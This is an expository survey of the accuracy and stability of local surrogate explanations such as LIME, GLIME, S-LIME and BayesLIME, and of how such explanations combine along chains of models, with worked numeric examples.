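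A short explanation can be much less accurate than a long one. In experiments by Koriche and colleagues on a dataset about cancer drugs with 1,652 on/off features, the best five-coefficient function their solver found had an average squared error of 0.018 (after division by 4, as in all their results). A function with over a thousand coefficients reached 0.003. Few people would want to read the longer explanation, so the extra error may well be worth accepting, as long as the reader knows that a feature left out of the explanation isn't necessarily unimportant.

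### A fit that misses the model's own output

LIME's linear function often doesn't reproduce the model's output even for the input it is explaining. For a linear model, the fitted value at the input approaches the model's average output over the input's bins as the number of samples grows. In the example with one point per mark, a candidate with 55 marks gets a fitted value of 62.5, which is 7.5 points too high. Garreau and von Luxburg proved that this local error generally does not approach zero with more samples.

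Koriche and colleagues measured the same gap for ten inputs from each of their 16 datasets, again with 5,000 samples and five coefficients. LIME's function differed from the model's output in all 160 cases. The average gap ranged from 0.026 on a dataset of medical charges to 0.783 on Nomao, a classification dataset, on a scale where outputs run from −1 to +1. In 7 of the 80 classification cases the gap was above 1, which is large enough to put the fitted value on the wrong side of zero. The distance between the two classes is 2, so Koriche and colleagues are mistaken when they say these gaps exceed it.

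They then compared LIME with their own anchored methods, which have no such gap. They measured relevance error, which is how far the model's output differs from its output for the original input, across inputs with the same fitted value as the original.

| Dataset | On/off features | Relevance error, exact solver | Relevance error, LIME |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit Approval | 17 | 0.007 | 0.043 |
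| COMPAS | 20 | 0.070 | 0.137 |
| Postoperative | 23 | 0.069 | 0.142 |
| Heart Disease | 37 | 0.070 | 0.124 |
| Adult | 42 | 0.094 | 0.136 |
| Nomao | 149 | 0.225 | 0.405 |
| Speed Dating | 180 | 0.196 | 0.257 |
| Musk | 644 | 0.102 | 0.133 |
| Medical Charges | 12 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| California Housing | 32 | 0.017 | 0.022 |
| Forest Fires | 40 | 0.005 | 0.006 |
| Seoul Bike Sharing | 46 | 0.022 | 0.026 |
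| Student Performance | 69 | 0.014 | 0.019 |
| NCI 60 Thioguanine | 188 | 0.039 | 0.052 |
| Communities and Crime | 367 | 0.032 | 0.038 |
| Cancer Drug Response | 1,652 | 0.038 | 0.047 |

LIME did worse on 15 datasets and tied on one. The results varied widely between inputs, so the difference on any single dataset is uncertain, but the direction is consistent. Extra samples didn't help LIME. On the four datasets where Koriche and colleagues varied the number of samples, their methods had a lower relevance error with 100 samples than LIME had with 100,000.

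The gap at the input is an incomplete explanation for the relevance error. Adding a constant to LIME's function would close the gap but leave the relevance error unchanged, because the same inputs would still share the original input's fitted value. Unless the coefficients happen to cancel, those are the inputs that match the original on the chosen features. The comparison therefore mostly tests which features each method selects and provides little evidence about the accuracy of the slopes.

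Forcing the function through the model's output can still change the slopes, and therefore the selection. It does not change the exact slopes in a symmetric neighbourhood such as the ball, but it can with on/off features, because each can change in only one direction from its original value. For the cover letter with two phrases, the equal-weight fit had slopes of 0.35 and 0.25 and gave the full letter a value of 0.825, while its actual score is 0.9. Requiring the fit to pass through 0.9 changes the slopes to 0.4 and 0.3.

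Forcing the match can also increase the average squared error. LIME's error was lower than the exact solver's in 104 of the 160 cases, and its advantage was greatest where it missed the model's output by the most. Someone who wants a good approximation across the whole neighbourhood may reasonably prefer the fit without the constraint.

### Inputs that no real candidate could have

Sampling methods usually alter each feature independently. Garreau and von Luxburg point out that even features that are highly correlated in the training data are uncorrelated in tabular LIME's samples. If a hiring model used age and years of experience, one altered candidate in sixteen would have an age in the youngest quarter and experience in the longest quarter. This could produce impossible applicants, such as a 22-year-old with 30 years of experience.

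The model still returns a score for such a candidate, but nothing in its training data determined what that score should be. Suppose it gives these impossible candidates 40 extra points. For a real candidate in the youngest quarter, a quarter of the altered versions with a similar age get the extra points. With equal weights, the coefficient for being young is then 10, although the model never gives a real candidate points for being young. A firm could also exploit this with a model that scores impossible candidates fairly and real ones unfairly. Garreau and Mardaoui list vulnerability to adversarial attacks among LIME's well-known weaknesses.

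More queries only make the estimate of the model's behaviour on impossible inputs more precise. Shrinking the neighbourhood helps more, because a candidate whose age and experience each shift by a few months is still plausible. Sampling from real records would keep the correlation between age and experience but make their effects harder to separate. If the two always rise together, realistic queries cannot show which of them the model uses.

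### When a steady bias is acceptable

One defense of a biased method is that its estimates often vary less for the same number of queries. An estimate with a bias of 0.01 and a standard error of 0.005 has a typical error of 0.011, whereas the unbiased least-squares estimate from 50 queries earlier had a standard error of 0.026. Another defense is that many users need only the order of the features.

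Bias does not change the order of the features by slope size if it multiplies every slope by the same positive number, as a ridge penalty does when all features vary equally in the samples. Otherwise, two features stay in the right order if their true slopes differ in size by more than their two biases combined. For example, if no bias exceeds 0.05, slopes of 0.3 and 0.1 will stay in the right order, but slopes of 0.12 and 0.1 may not.

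Tabular LIME doesn't reliably meet either condition, because its constant of proportionality differs between features and can be zero or negative. Its large coefficients are still useful for checking whether a model relies on something it shouldn't, such as a postcode. Garreau and von Luxburg advise against taking the coefficients' values too seriously.

An applicant who wants to know how many points another year of experience would add needs accurate slope sizes, not just a correct ranking. So does an analyst who multiplies explanations along a chain, because the sizes of the slopes carry through to the result. In both cases the analyst can first test the method on an invented linear function with known slopes, using the same input ranges and settings. If the function adds one point per mark and the method uses four bins, the test would return −16.7 for a candidate with 45 marks, which is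 clearly not the true slope of 1.

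## How much sampled explanations vary, and how this is reduced

An analyst can check whether an explanation is unstable, without knowing the true slopes, by explaining the same input again with the same settings but new random samples and comparing the results. Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021), in *S-LIME*, did this with a random forest that classifies breast tumours from 30 measurements. They used LIME to explain one prediction 100 times, with 1,000 altered inputs each time, and kept the five leading features from each run. Only three features appeared in all 100 lists.

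### Measures of stability

The most common measure is the Jaccard index, the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of five features score 4/6, or 0.67, if they share four features, and 3/7, or 0.43, if they share three. Researchers usually make 10 or 20 runs and average the index over all pairs.

The index ignores the order of the features, so Zhou and colleagues computed it separately for the top feature, the top two, and so on up to the top five. For one tumour, 20 runs of LIME scored 0.61 for the top feature and 1.0 for the top two. The same two features always ranked highest, but their order sometimes changed. If one of them came first in 15 runs and the other in 5, the score for the top feature would be 0.61.

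A Jaccard index is hard to interpret without knowing the score expected by chance. If an image has 40 patches, two random lists of 20 score about 0.34 on average, so a score of 0.4 is hardly better than chance.

*When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026) instead uses Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the complete rankings from two runs. The correlation is 1 if the rankings are identical and about 0 if they are unrelated. Irrelevant features can lower it, because their order is mostly noise. Some measures, such as rank-biased overlap, reduce this problem by giving more weight to the top of the list. *Towards Robust and Accurate Stability Estimation of Local Surrogate Models* (2025) compares nine measures, including weighted and unweighted versions of the Jaccard index.

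The standard deviation of each slope over the runs shows how much the slope varies, which none of these measures does, and estimates its standard error. It also indicates how far to trust the sign. If the errors are roughly Gaussian, a slope as large as its standard error has the wrong sign in 16% of runs, and a slope twice as large in 2.3%.

Knab and colleagues use "stability" to describe how much an explanation changes with new samples, small changes to the input, or changes to the model. Only the variation between repeated runs on the same input and model is pure sampling error.

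### GLIME: sampling where the weights are

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) traces much of LIME's instability on images to its weights. In the paper's version of LIME, a copy of the image with k patches switched off has the weight exp(−k/σ²), where σ is the kernel width, 0.25 by default. The weight is about 10⁻⁷ with one patch off and about 10⁻⁷⁰ with ten off.

Switching patches off at random almost never produces copies close enough to the original to carry much weight in the fit. For an image with 20 patches, only about one copy in 50,000 has at most one patch switched off. Each additional patch switched off divides a copy's weight by almost nine million, so the few altered copies closest to the original outweigh all the others. The ridge penalty is then much stronger than the data and pushes every coefficient almost to zero. LIME still ranks these tiny coefficients, but the ranking depends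 on which few copies happened to be closest.

The effective number of samples measures how much information is lost by weighting samples unequally. It is the square of the sum of the weights divided by the sum of their squares. For a thousand samples, it is 1,000 if the weights are equal and about 1 if a single sample has nearly all the weight.

This problem depends on how LIME measures distance. Tan and colleagues explicitly chose a distance that the original LIME paper suggests for images. With the distance described earlier, the 5,000 copies of the truck photograph are equivalent to about 4,800 equally weighted ones, so Tan and colleagues' most extreme results for LIME don't apply when that distance is used.

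Their remedy, GLIME-Binomial, moves the weights into the sampling distribution. Each switched-off patch multiplies a copy's weight by e^(−1/σ²), so weighting the copies is equivalent to keeping each patch independently with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)). GLIME-Binomial draws its copies this way and weights them equally. It has the same large-sample limit as LIME but doesn't use queries on copies that would have negligible weight in LIME's fit.

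Tan and colleagues tested the methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, with 10 random seeds for each. At σ = 0.25, LIME's Jaccard index for the top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples. Removing the weights made LIME more stable at small σ, which supports their diagnosis. They report that GLIME gave stable explanations with only 200 to 400 samples.

The table's two middle columns show values calculated for an image with 20 patches, and the last column shows measured results for GLIME-Binomial with 1,024 samples.

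| Kernel width σ | Average patches off per GLIME-Binomial copy | Effective copies per 1,000 in weighted LIME | Top-20 Jaccard index, GLIME-Binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.000002 | About 1 | 0.998 |
| 0.5 | 0.36 | About 1 | 0.772 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 21 | 0.725 |
| 5 | 9.8 | 992 | 0.661 |

The near-perfect score at σ = 0.25 probably means very little. According to the formula, 1,024 copies of a 20-patch image have only a 0.2% chance of including even one with a patch off. Almost every explanation would then come from identical copies of the original, which contain no information about any patch. The other rows are more informative and show less agreement, with scores that correspond to lists sharing about 16 or 17 of their 20 patches.

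Tan and colleagues also claim that GLIME-Binomial converges exponentially faster than LIME. They prove that a certain number of samples is enough for each method, and the number for LIME contains the factor 2^(8d), where d is the number of patches. For 20 patches this factor is about 10⁴⁸. But these numbers are upper limits on the samples needed, so they don't prove that LIME needs more. Garreau and Mardaoui's bound for LIME, with the other distance and no ridge penalty, grows only as d⁷ (times a logarithm). The effective number of samples is better evidence for the claim. At σ = 1, each additional patch reduces it by 18%, so it falls exponentially with the number of patches.

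LIME's copies remain far from the original image even with better weighting. Tan and colleagues found that on ImageNet they are typically about 0.7‖**x**‖ from the original image **x**, where ‖**x**‖ is the Euclidean norm of its pixel values. Blacking out half of an image would give about this distance, since √0.5 is 0.71. Another version, GLIME-Gauss, adds Gaussian noise to the original instead, so it needs no fill colour and its copies can stay as close as the user wants. With 1,024 samples, its Jaccard index was between 0.90 and 0.92 at every σ in the table. However, it estimates a different quantity from LIME, so its greater stability doesn't make it a more precise estimate of LIME's coefficients.

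Many of LIME's random samples get weights close to zero, so *Green LIME* (2025) instead chooses the altered inputs by experimental design, the branch of statistics that plans which measurements to take.

### S-LIME: sampling until the order is settled

S-LIME deals with instability in the choice of features. LIME often chooses features with the lasso, which adds them one at a time, each time picking the one most strongly correlated with the part of the output that the fit doesn't yet explain. If two features are almost equally correlated with that part, which one is added depends on the random samples.

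Before accepting a feature, S-LIME tests whether a fresh set of samples would probably put the two leading candidates in the same order. If the test is inconclusive, it estimates how many samples it needs for a conclusive result, draws a new set of that size and starts again. At a 5% significance level, the gap between the candidates has to be at least 1.645 times the standard error of the difference between two runs. If the gap is 0.5 times that standard error after 1,000 samples, S-LIME draws a new set of about 10,800. Halving the true gap quadruples the number needed, and two exactly equal features can never be separated, so the user has to set a maximum number of samples.

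Zhou and colleagues compared S-LIME with LIME on 50 tumours and 50 hospital patients, explaining each case 20 times. For the patients, a recurrent neural network predicted sepsis from 600 features (25 measurements at each of 24 time points).

| Features on the list | Tumours, LIME | Tumours, S-LIME | Sepsis, LIME | Sepsis, S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
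| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

The comparison favours S-LIME because S-LIME could use many more samples. LIME always had 1,000, while S-LIME, which uses its test to decide when to stop sampling, could use up to 10,000 for the tumours and 100,000 for the patients. Zhou and colleagues don't report how LIME performs with the same number, so the table doesn't show how much of the improvement comes from the test and how much from the extra samples.

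They also show that the lasso can be unstable even when the model is exactly linear. With the function x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃, no noise and 1,000 samples, about 20% of runs selected x₃ before x₂. Ordinary least squares would return all three coefficients exactly in every run. The lasso selects a feature while most of the other features' effects are still unexplained, and those effects act like noise. An analyst with only twelve features can avoid this instability by keeping them all.

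### BayesLIME: an interval for each slope

In *Reliable Post hoc Explanations*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2020) leave LIME's coefficients unchanged but report how uncertain each one is. Their method, BayesLIME, treats the misfit of the linear function as Gaussian noise and uses the same queries to calculate a 95% credible interval for each coefficient, a range that contains the coefficient with 95% probability if the assumptions hold. In one example from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants, LIME ranked the features differently with 100 samples than with 2,000. The intervals from the 100 samples overlapped, which indicated that the ranking was still uncertain.

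To check the intervals, Slack and colleagues computed them from 100 samples and counted how often they contained the coefficient estimated from 10,000 samples. Across two tabular datasets and several image datasets, they did so 91.4% to 97.2% of the time, close to the intended 95%. For a similar version of SHAP, the range was 87.9% to 98.4%.

They also give a formula for the number of queries needed. For an interval that extends a distance W on either side of the coefficient, the total is about

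4s² / (π̄ (W/1.96)²),

where s² is the average weighted squared misfit and π̄ is the average weight, both estimated from a small initial sample. If s² = 0.01, π̄ = 0.5 and W = 0.02, the total is about 770 queries. This is another form of the standard-error formula, so halving W again quadruples the number. The number also varied greatly between inputs. For images of the handwritten digit 4, it ranged from 200 to 5,000 at the loosest precision they tried and from 200 to 20,000 at stricter ones.

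An interval measures the variation between runs. To reduce it, Slack and colleagues propose focused sampling, which more often selects altered inputs for which the current fit's predictions are least certain. On photographs of French bulldogs, it came within a fixed distance of the 10,000-sample explanation after 300 queries, while random sampling took more than 450. The 53% average improvement in stability that they highlight is for explanations of slightly different inputs, not repeated explanations of the same one.

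### What an interval leaves out

The coverage test compared LIME with itself, so it doesn't show whether LIME's coefficients are correct. An interval accounts for sampling error around the method's large-sample limit, but not for the lasting error between that limit and the true slope. For the candidate with 45 marks, tabular LIME with four bins has a limit of −16.7, although the true slope is 1. More queries would narrow the interval around −16.7, making the wrong value look more convincing.

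Rounding can have the same effect. In the earlier example where every query returned 0.70, an ordinary confidence interval for the slope would run from zero to zero and exclude the true value of 0.1.

Even for sampling error, an interval's stated percentage depends on the assumptions about the misfit. If a model's curvature comes from the product of two inputs, the standard errors of their slopes are about 53% larger than the usual formula gives, so a nominal 95% interval for one of those slopes would contain the exact value only about 80% of the time. The percentage also applies to one slope at a time. If the errors in twelve slopes are independent, all twelve 95% intervals contain their exact values in only 54% of explanations.

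An interval for one model also doesn't cover the variation from retraining it. *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness* (2026) compares explanations from 100 equivalent versions of a language model, all with perfect test accuracy. On a simple task the explanations were almost identical, but they agreed slightly less when the words in the training sentences were shuffled.

### The cost of queries to language models

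Repeated runs are practical for a random forest on a laptop, but much less so for a large language model that charges for every query. A text can also have hundreds of features if each word counts as one.

*LAMP* (Chen, Ko et al., 2025) measured how well LIME's linear functions fit commercial language models on three text classification tasks. R², the share of the variation in the outputs that the linear function accounts for, was 0.38 to 0.46 for GPT-4.1-mini and 0.14 to 0.32 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Newer models may give different results, but at these levels the linear function leaves most of the variation unexplained, so estimating its slopes takes many samples.

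Suppose a text has d words with equally large effects, and LIME keeps or removes each word with equal probability and weights all copies equally. With N queries, the relative squared standard error of each coefficient is then roughly d(1 − R²)/(R²N). For 100 words and an R² of 0.4, a relative standard error of 10% requires 15,000 queries. Even at a tenth of a cent per query, one explanation costs $15, and repeating it once to check its stability doubles the cost. If only ten words matter and R² is the same, 1,500 queries give the same relative error.

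LAMP reduces the computation needed by using fewer features. It prompts the language model for the reasons behind its answer and the importance of each, and combines the reasons into about five factors. Then it changes the stated importances, queries the model again and fits a linear function. The result describes how the answer depends on the model's stated reasons, not on the words of the text. Chen and colleagues also point out that a language model can give different outputs for identical inputs. When this happens, fixing the random seed of the explanation method doesn't guarantee the same explanation.

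Most stability measurements for language models compare explanations before and after a change to the input. *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems* (2026) does this for the five most important words, which it finds by removing one word at a time, without random sampling. The average Jaccard index between the two sets of words was 0.60 to 0.62 for two older models, BERT and RoBERTa, and 0.85 to 0.89 for four larger Qwen and Llama models. For BERT on a subset of 180 texts, the index was 0.51 with LIME and 0.55 with word removal. Some of that difference may come from LIME's sampling error, which repeated runs on unchanged texts would have measured.

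*LIME-LLM* (2026) uses a language model to write fluent altered sentences instead of deleting words. It lists the amount of computation required as an open concern, and its tests don't include generative models. Little is therefore still known about how much LIME's explanations of current language models vary from run to run.

### Checking explanations from outside

A rejected applicant receives a decision and one explanation, and can't rerun the explanation. The firm that provides them may have reasons to make its model look fair. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024), in *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, ask whether many applicants could check such explanations by pooling what they received.

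In this setting, the model makes yes/no decisions, and each explanation consists of a region around the applicant and a simple rule that should match the model there. The auditor sees a random sample of applicants with their decisions and explanations, but can't submit invented applicants. The auditor wants to estimate how many explanations disagree with the model too often within their own regions.

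The auditor can test an explanation only on other applicants who fall inside its region. Measuring a disagreement rate of 10% with a standard error of one percentage point requires about 900 such applicants. If the region contains one applicant in 1,000, the auditor needs data on about 900,000 applicants.

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg prove that, in the worst case, combining a few observations from each of many regions does not avoid this problem. They construct models for which a few observations in a region give no information about whether its explanation is good. The number of applicants needed grows roughly as 1/λ, where λ is the share of the population in the smallest region. They also give an auditing method whose data requirement grows at the same rate, so the size of the regions determines the difficulty.

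The share of applicants in a region shrinks quickly as the number of features grows. If features are independent and evenly spread, a region covering a fifth of each feature's range contains 4% of applicants when there are two features and about one in 244 million when there are twelve.

Making the regions larger may make the explanations less accurate. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg describe data on three concentric spheres, where the model outputs "no" on the middle sphere and "yes" on the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation over a ball either is wrong for at least a sixth of the data in the ball or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the population, where d is the number of features. With twelve features, that is one person in 177,147. The example is artificial, but models commonly have curved boundaries that a straight one can match only over a short distance.

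They conclude that groups of users can never verify explanations this way and that an auditor needs more access, possibly to the model's parameters or training data. For this check, black-box access may be enough, because an auditor who can choose the queries can place all 900 inside the region, however many features the model has. The firm would have to state the region, which many explanations leave out. The auditor would also be testing the rule on invented applicants, some of whom may be unlike any real one.

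## Combining explanations along a chain of models

Suppose a hiring tool rejects an applicant, who asks the tool's developer for an explanation. The tool bases its score partly on the outputs of other firms' models. In the setting of Hopkins and colleagues, the developer knows those models only through their suppliers' explanations, and has to combine these into an explanation of the whole system.

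In a chain of models, each model is a stage that takes the previous stage's output as its input. An end-to-end explanation treats the whole chain as one function. The analyst shifts the original input, runs every stage, and fits slopes to the final output. A composed explanation, which Hopkins and colleagues call the supply-chain explanation, is the product of the stages' separate explanations.

*Explaining a Series of Models by Propagating Shapley Values* (Chen, Lundberg and Lee, 2021) had already described the problem in consumer finance, where a bank's loan model may use a credit score produced by another company's model. Companies don't share these proprietary models. The bank can't easily fit an end-to-end explanation without access to the credit model, because the credit company would have to score hundreds of slightly altered versions of one customer's data.

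### The chain rule

For Jacobians, multiplying the stages is exactly right. Suppose a supplier's model produces two numbers from a candidate's years of experience *a* and test mark *b*: a rating q = 2a + 0.5b + 0.1ab and a predicted stay in years, t = 0.5a − 0.01b. These are the two formulas from the first example, so the candidate with 5 years and a mark of 60 has a rating of 70 and a predicted stay of 1.9 years. The employer's hiring tool then computes

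s = q²/100 + 4t,

which is 56.6 for this candidate. The tool's slopes are 2q/100 = 1.4 per rating point and 4 per year of predicted stay.

The rating rises at a rate of 8 per year of experience, and the predicted stay at a rate of 0.5. The final score therefore rises at a rate of 1.4 × 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 13.2 points per year. For the test mark, the rate is 1.4 × 1 + 4 × (−0.01) = 1.36. These two rates are the entries of the matrix product of the tool's Jacobian, (1.4, 4), and the supplier's, which has rows (8, 1) and (0.5, −0.01). A longer chain only adds more matrices to the product.

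Hopkins and colleagues apply the same rule to sampled explanations. The firm furthest upstream fits the slopes of its model with respect to the original input **x** and passes them on. The next firm fits the slopes of its own model, multiplies the two sets and passes on the result. Their formula for firm *i* is

Ê(fᵢ, **x**) = Σⱼ Ê(hᵢ, **z**ᵢ)ᵀ Ê(fⱼ, **x**).

Here hᵢ is the firm's own model, **z**ᵢ is everything that model receives, and fⱼ is the chain up to and including supplier *j*. The sum runs over the firm's direct suppliers.

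The formula needs two corrections before it can be computed. Under the paper's definition, an explanation has one row per input, so the second factor also needs a transpose, and each supplier's term should use only the slopes of hᵢ with respect to that supplier's output. The definition also omits a factor of δ, which doesn't affect the ranking of one model's features but does matter when explanations are multiplied. Each printed explanation is too small by a factor of δ, so a product of three is too small by a factor of δ³, while the end-to-end explanation is too small only by a factor of δ. The product and the end-to-end explanation can be compared only after the missing factors are restored.

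### The missing direct path

There is also a gap in the rule itself. Hopkins and colleagues define the hiring tool as a function of **x** and the suppliers' outputs together, so the candidate's details reach it both directly and through the suppliers. The full chain rule has a term for each:

slopes of h with respect to **x**, plus Σⱼ (slopes of h with respect to output *j*) × (slopes of fⱼ with respect to **x**).

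The printed rule contains only the sum. This omission is in both the April 2025 version of the paper by Hopkins and colleagues and the AIES conference version from later that year.

Suppose the hiring tool also takes the candidate's experience as a direct input and subtracts 15 points for every year beyond the third, because experienced staff cost more. The true slope is now 13.2 − 15 = −1.8 points per year, but the printed rule still gives 13.2. In a chain of five models that each receive **x** as well as the previous output, **x** affects the final score by five routes, and the rule counts only the one that passes through all five models.

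The omission makes no difference in a strict chain, where each stage sees only the output of the one before. The proof of Hopkins and colleagues' theorem on compounding errors uses the chain rule for this case, although in the example that introduces it, every model also receives **x**. Every model also receives **x** in their simulations, and the description of the simulations refers back to the printed rule. Fixing the rule requires no further estimation, because a developer who explains its own model with respect to all its inputs already has the missing slopes.

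### What goes wrong at a finite radius

Local linear explanations generally match Jacobians only as the radius shrinks to zero. The proof by Hopkins and colleagues therefore includes a remainder that disappears in that limit. Their theorem holds "as δ → 0", but a sampled explanation always has a radius above zero.

Engineers who study nonlinear systems met the same difficulty earlier. In *Structure Discrimination in Block-Oriented Models Using Linear Approximations*, Schoukens, Pintelon and colleagues (2015) wanted to use linear approximations of a system's behaviour at different operating points to infer its structure. They pointed out that the best linear approximation of two systems in series is not the product of their separate best linear approximations. They therefore worked with infinitely small input signals, for which the product rule holds, and acknowledged that nobody can use such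 signals in practice.

Even in the limit of vanishing Gaussian signals, their theorem requires the nonlinear stage before the last to be differentiable at the operating point, though the last may have a kink there. Otherwise, the composed slope can differ from the end-to-end slope. For example, max(0, x) has a fitted slope of 0.5 at zero, whatever the radius. Applying it twice gives max(0, x) again, so the end-to-end slope is still 0.5, but the composed slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. The second stage's slope of 0.5 depends on negative inputs, which the first stage has already removed.

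For smooth stages, the size of the mismatch follows from the earlier formula for smoothing bias. Take one input and two stages, f(x) = h(g(x)). The exact explanation of any smooth function φ is about φ′ + δ²φ‴/10. Multiplying the explanations of h and g, and subtracting the explanation of f, leaves

composed − end-to-end ≈ (δ²/10) · [h‴g′(1 − g′²) − 3h″g′g″].

The derivatives of g are taken at x and those of h at g(x). The part with 1 − g′² comes from mismatched neighbourhoods. If x moves by up to δ, g's output moves by up to about g′δ, but the developer explains h over a radius of δ. The part with h″g″ appears when both g and h are curved.

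If h is linear, both parts vanish and the product is exact at any radius. An employer whose tool adds up suppliers' scores with fixed weights can therefore combine the suppliers' exact explanations without mismatch, provided they all use the same neighbourhood of **x**.

If h is curved, two stages are enough for a large mismatch. Suppose the supplier's stage multiplies its input by 4 and the developer's stage takes the sine. At x = 0 with a radius of 0.5, the supplier's explanation is exactly 4 and the developer's is 0.975, so the composed slope is 3.90. The end-to-end slope is 2.61, because the sine receives inputs from −2 to 2, where it bends considerably. If the supplier instead passes on x unchanged and the developer's stage computes sin(4y), the whole chain is the same function, but the composed slope is now 2.61, matching the end-to-end slope. The composed explanation therefore depends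 on how the chain is divided between firms, and even on the units in which a supplier reports its output.

### Twenty sines in a row

Small mismatches build up in longer chains. Suppose a chain applies the sine function 20 times, starting from x = 0. Sine has a slope of 1 at zero, so the gradient of the whole chain is also 1. With a radius of 0.5, the exact local explanation of a single sine is

3(sin δ − δ cos δ)/δ³ = 0.9752.

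Without sampling error, the composed explanation is 0.9752²⁰, or about 0.61, and fitting one straight line to the output of the entire chain over the same range gives about 0.72.

| Sines in the chain | Gradient | Composed explanation | End-to-end explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 5 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| 10 | 1 | 0.78 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 1 | 0.61 | 0.72 |
| 50 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.56 |

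The composed explanation shrinks by 2.5% at every stage, because each stage's explanation has the same smoothing bias and the biases multiply. It therefore shrinks exponentially with the length of the chain. The end-to-end explanation shrinks more slowly. For long chains, its size is proportional to one over the square root of the number of stages.

The difference arises because the composed explanation describes the later stages over a wider range of inputs than the earlier stages produce. Each sine compresses its input slightly, so when x varies between −0.5 and 0.5, the input to the twentieth sine varies only between −0.31 and 0.31, where the sine is closer to linear. If each explanation covered only the range that reaches its stage, the product would be about 0.74, which is much closer to 0.72. A small gap remains, partly because the sines' outputs are concentrated towards the ends of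 the range.

A smaller radius nearly eliminates the mismatch. At a radius of 0.1, both explanations of the 20-stage chain are about 0.98, and they differ by 0.0005. But a small radius magnifies rounding and noise in the outputs, and every stage may have its own rounding and noise. The example is also unusually long. With five sines the mismatch is little more than 1%, so it may be small for a short chain of gently curving models. The developer can't confirm this from the suppliers' slopes alone, which contain no information about curvature.

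### Approximations that do compose

Multiplying explanations along the chain is exact over a finite distance if the firms compare two particular inputs instead of fitting slopes. In the hiring example, an extra year raises the rating from 70 to 78 and the predicted stay from 1.9 to 2.4 years. The change in rating adds 11.84 points to the hiring tool's score, or 1.48 per rating point, and the change in predicted stay adds 4 points per year. The total is 1.48 × 8 + 4 × 0.5 = 13.84, which is exactly how much the final score rises, whereas multiplying the Jacobians gave 13.2.

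Chen, Lundberg and Lee's DeepSHAP compares the customer with a reference customer. At each stage, it splits the change in output among the inputs, so that the shares add up to the actual change, and divides each share by the change in that input. The next firm upstream multiplies the result by its own shares. The method repeats this for many reference customers and averages the results. All the firms have to use the same reference customers, and the answer is a set of contributions relative to those customers rather than a set of slopes.

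Worst-case errors in the outputs of composed approximations also follow a simple rule. Glunt, Siefert and colleagues (2024), in *Error Bounds for Compositions of Piecewise Affine Approximations*, replace each function in a chain with straight segments. If the approximation of g is wrong by at most ε, and the approximation of f is wrong by at most τ, then the composed approximation of f(g(x)) is wrong by at most

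τ + D·ε,

where D is the steepest slope of the approximation of f. If the segments of that approximation join points on the curve of f, the steepest slope of f itself can take its place.

One example is (sin(1/x))² for x between 1 and 3, split into a reciprocal, a sine and a square. If each step adds an error of at most 0.01, the bound on the total error grows from 0.01 after the reciprocal to 0.0194 after the sine and 0.0427 after the square. Such bounds are usually pessimistic. For a more complicated function with two inputs, the bound was 0.445, while the largest error found was about 0.33.

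For the 20 sines, each straight line with slope 0.9752 differs from the sine by at most 0.0082 between −0.5 and 0.5. The rule guarantees that the composed line is within 0.13 of the chain's true output, and the largest actual error is about 0.06. This guarantee requires each approximation to cover every value that the previous function can produce, so a supplier in a chain should state the range over which its explanation holds, and the next firm should check that its own explanation covers the resulting outputs.

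However, the bound applies to outputs, not slopes. The function x + 0.01 sin(1000x) stays within 0.01 of x, but its slope ranges from −9 to 11. A composed explanation can therefore predict the final score well over the neighbourhood and still differ greatly from the chain's gradient.

In *Categorical Explaining Functors*, Fioravanti, Giannini and colleagues prove exact results for explanations that are logical rules instead of slopes. To extract a rule, they round every input and output to 0 or 1, for example at a threshold of 0.5. (They write this rounding as δ, which is not a radius here.) They call a function coherent if rounding its inputs first never changes its rounded output. If every stage is coherent, so is the chain, and combining the stages' rules gives exactly the rule of the whole chain.

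One incoherent stage can break this. In their counterexample, the first function returns 0.2 for inputs below 0.5 and 1 for all others. The second returns 0 for an input of exactly 0 and 1 for anything larger. After rounding, both functions have the rule "high if the input is high", so combining them gives the same rule for the chain. But the chain always returns 1, because the second function returns 1 for 0.2, even though 0.2 rounds to 0. The separate explanation of the second function relies on inputs that the first never produces, as with the mismatched neighbourhoods of the sines.

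Fioravanti and colleagues also prove that no general repair can be applied one stage at a time and always give the same result as repairing the whole chain. A repair might leave coherent functions alone but change an incoherent function g at some input a. If the stage before g always outputs a, the whole chain is constant and therefore coherent, so repairing it as a whole changes nothing, while repairing g separately changes the chain's output.

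The experiments are small and use single functions of two inputs rather than chains of models from different firms. For a function that adds two inputs and caps the total at 1, the extracted rules were right for 67% and 76% of test points, depending on the class. Adding a feature that marks the incoherent inputs raised both figures to 84%. The theorems don't apply to slopes, but they support the same practical conclusion, that a good explanation of every stage is not enough and each stage must also have a property that guarantees the explanations will fit together.

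### Which explanation answers which question

An applicant who wants to know how another year of experience would change the decision needs the end-to-end explanation, fitted over changes of about a year. If nobody can query the whole chain, a composed explanation can substitute for it, but this works well only if the radius is small or the later stages are nearly linear over the values they receive.

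For a question about one firm's model, the explanation of that stage is the right one. A developer who suspects that a supplier's rating depends on applicants' postcodes should look at the rating's slopes, because a later stage could cancel the effect in the final score. The end-to-end explanation also can't show which stage produced an effect. Hopkins and colleagues describe AI supply chains as non-modular when different sets of component models produce the same final behaviour. The two ways of building sin(4x) are a simple case, since their end-to-end explanations are identical even though the supplier multiplies by 4 in one and the developer does in the other.

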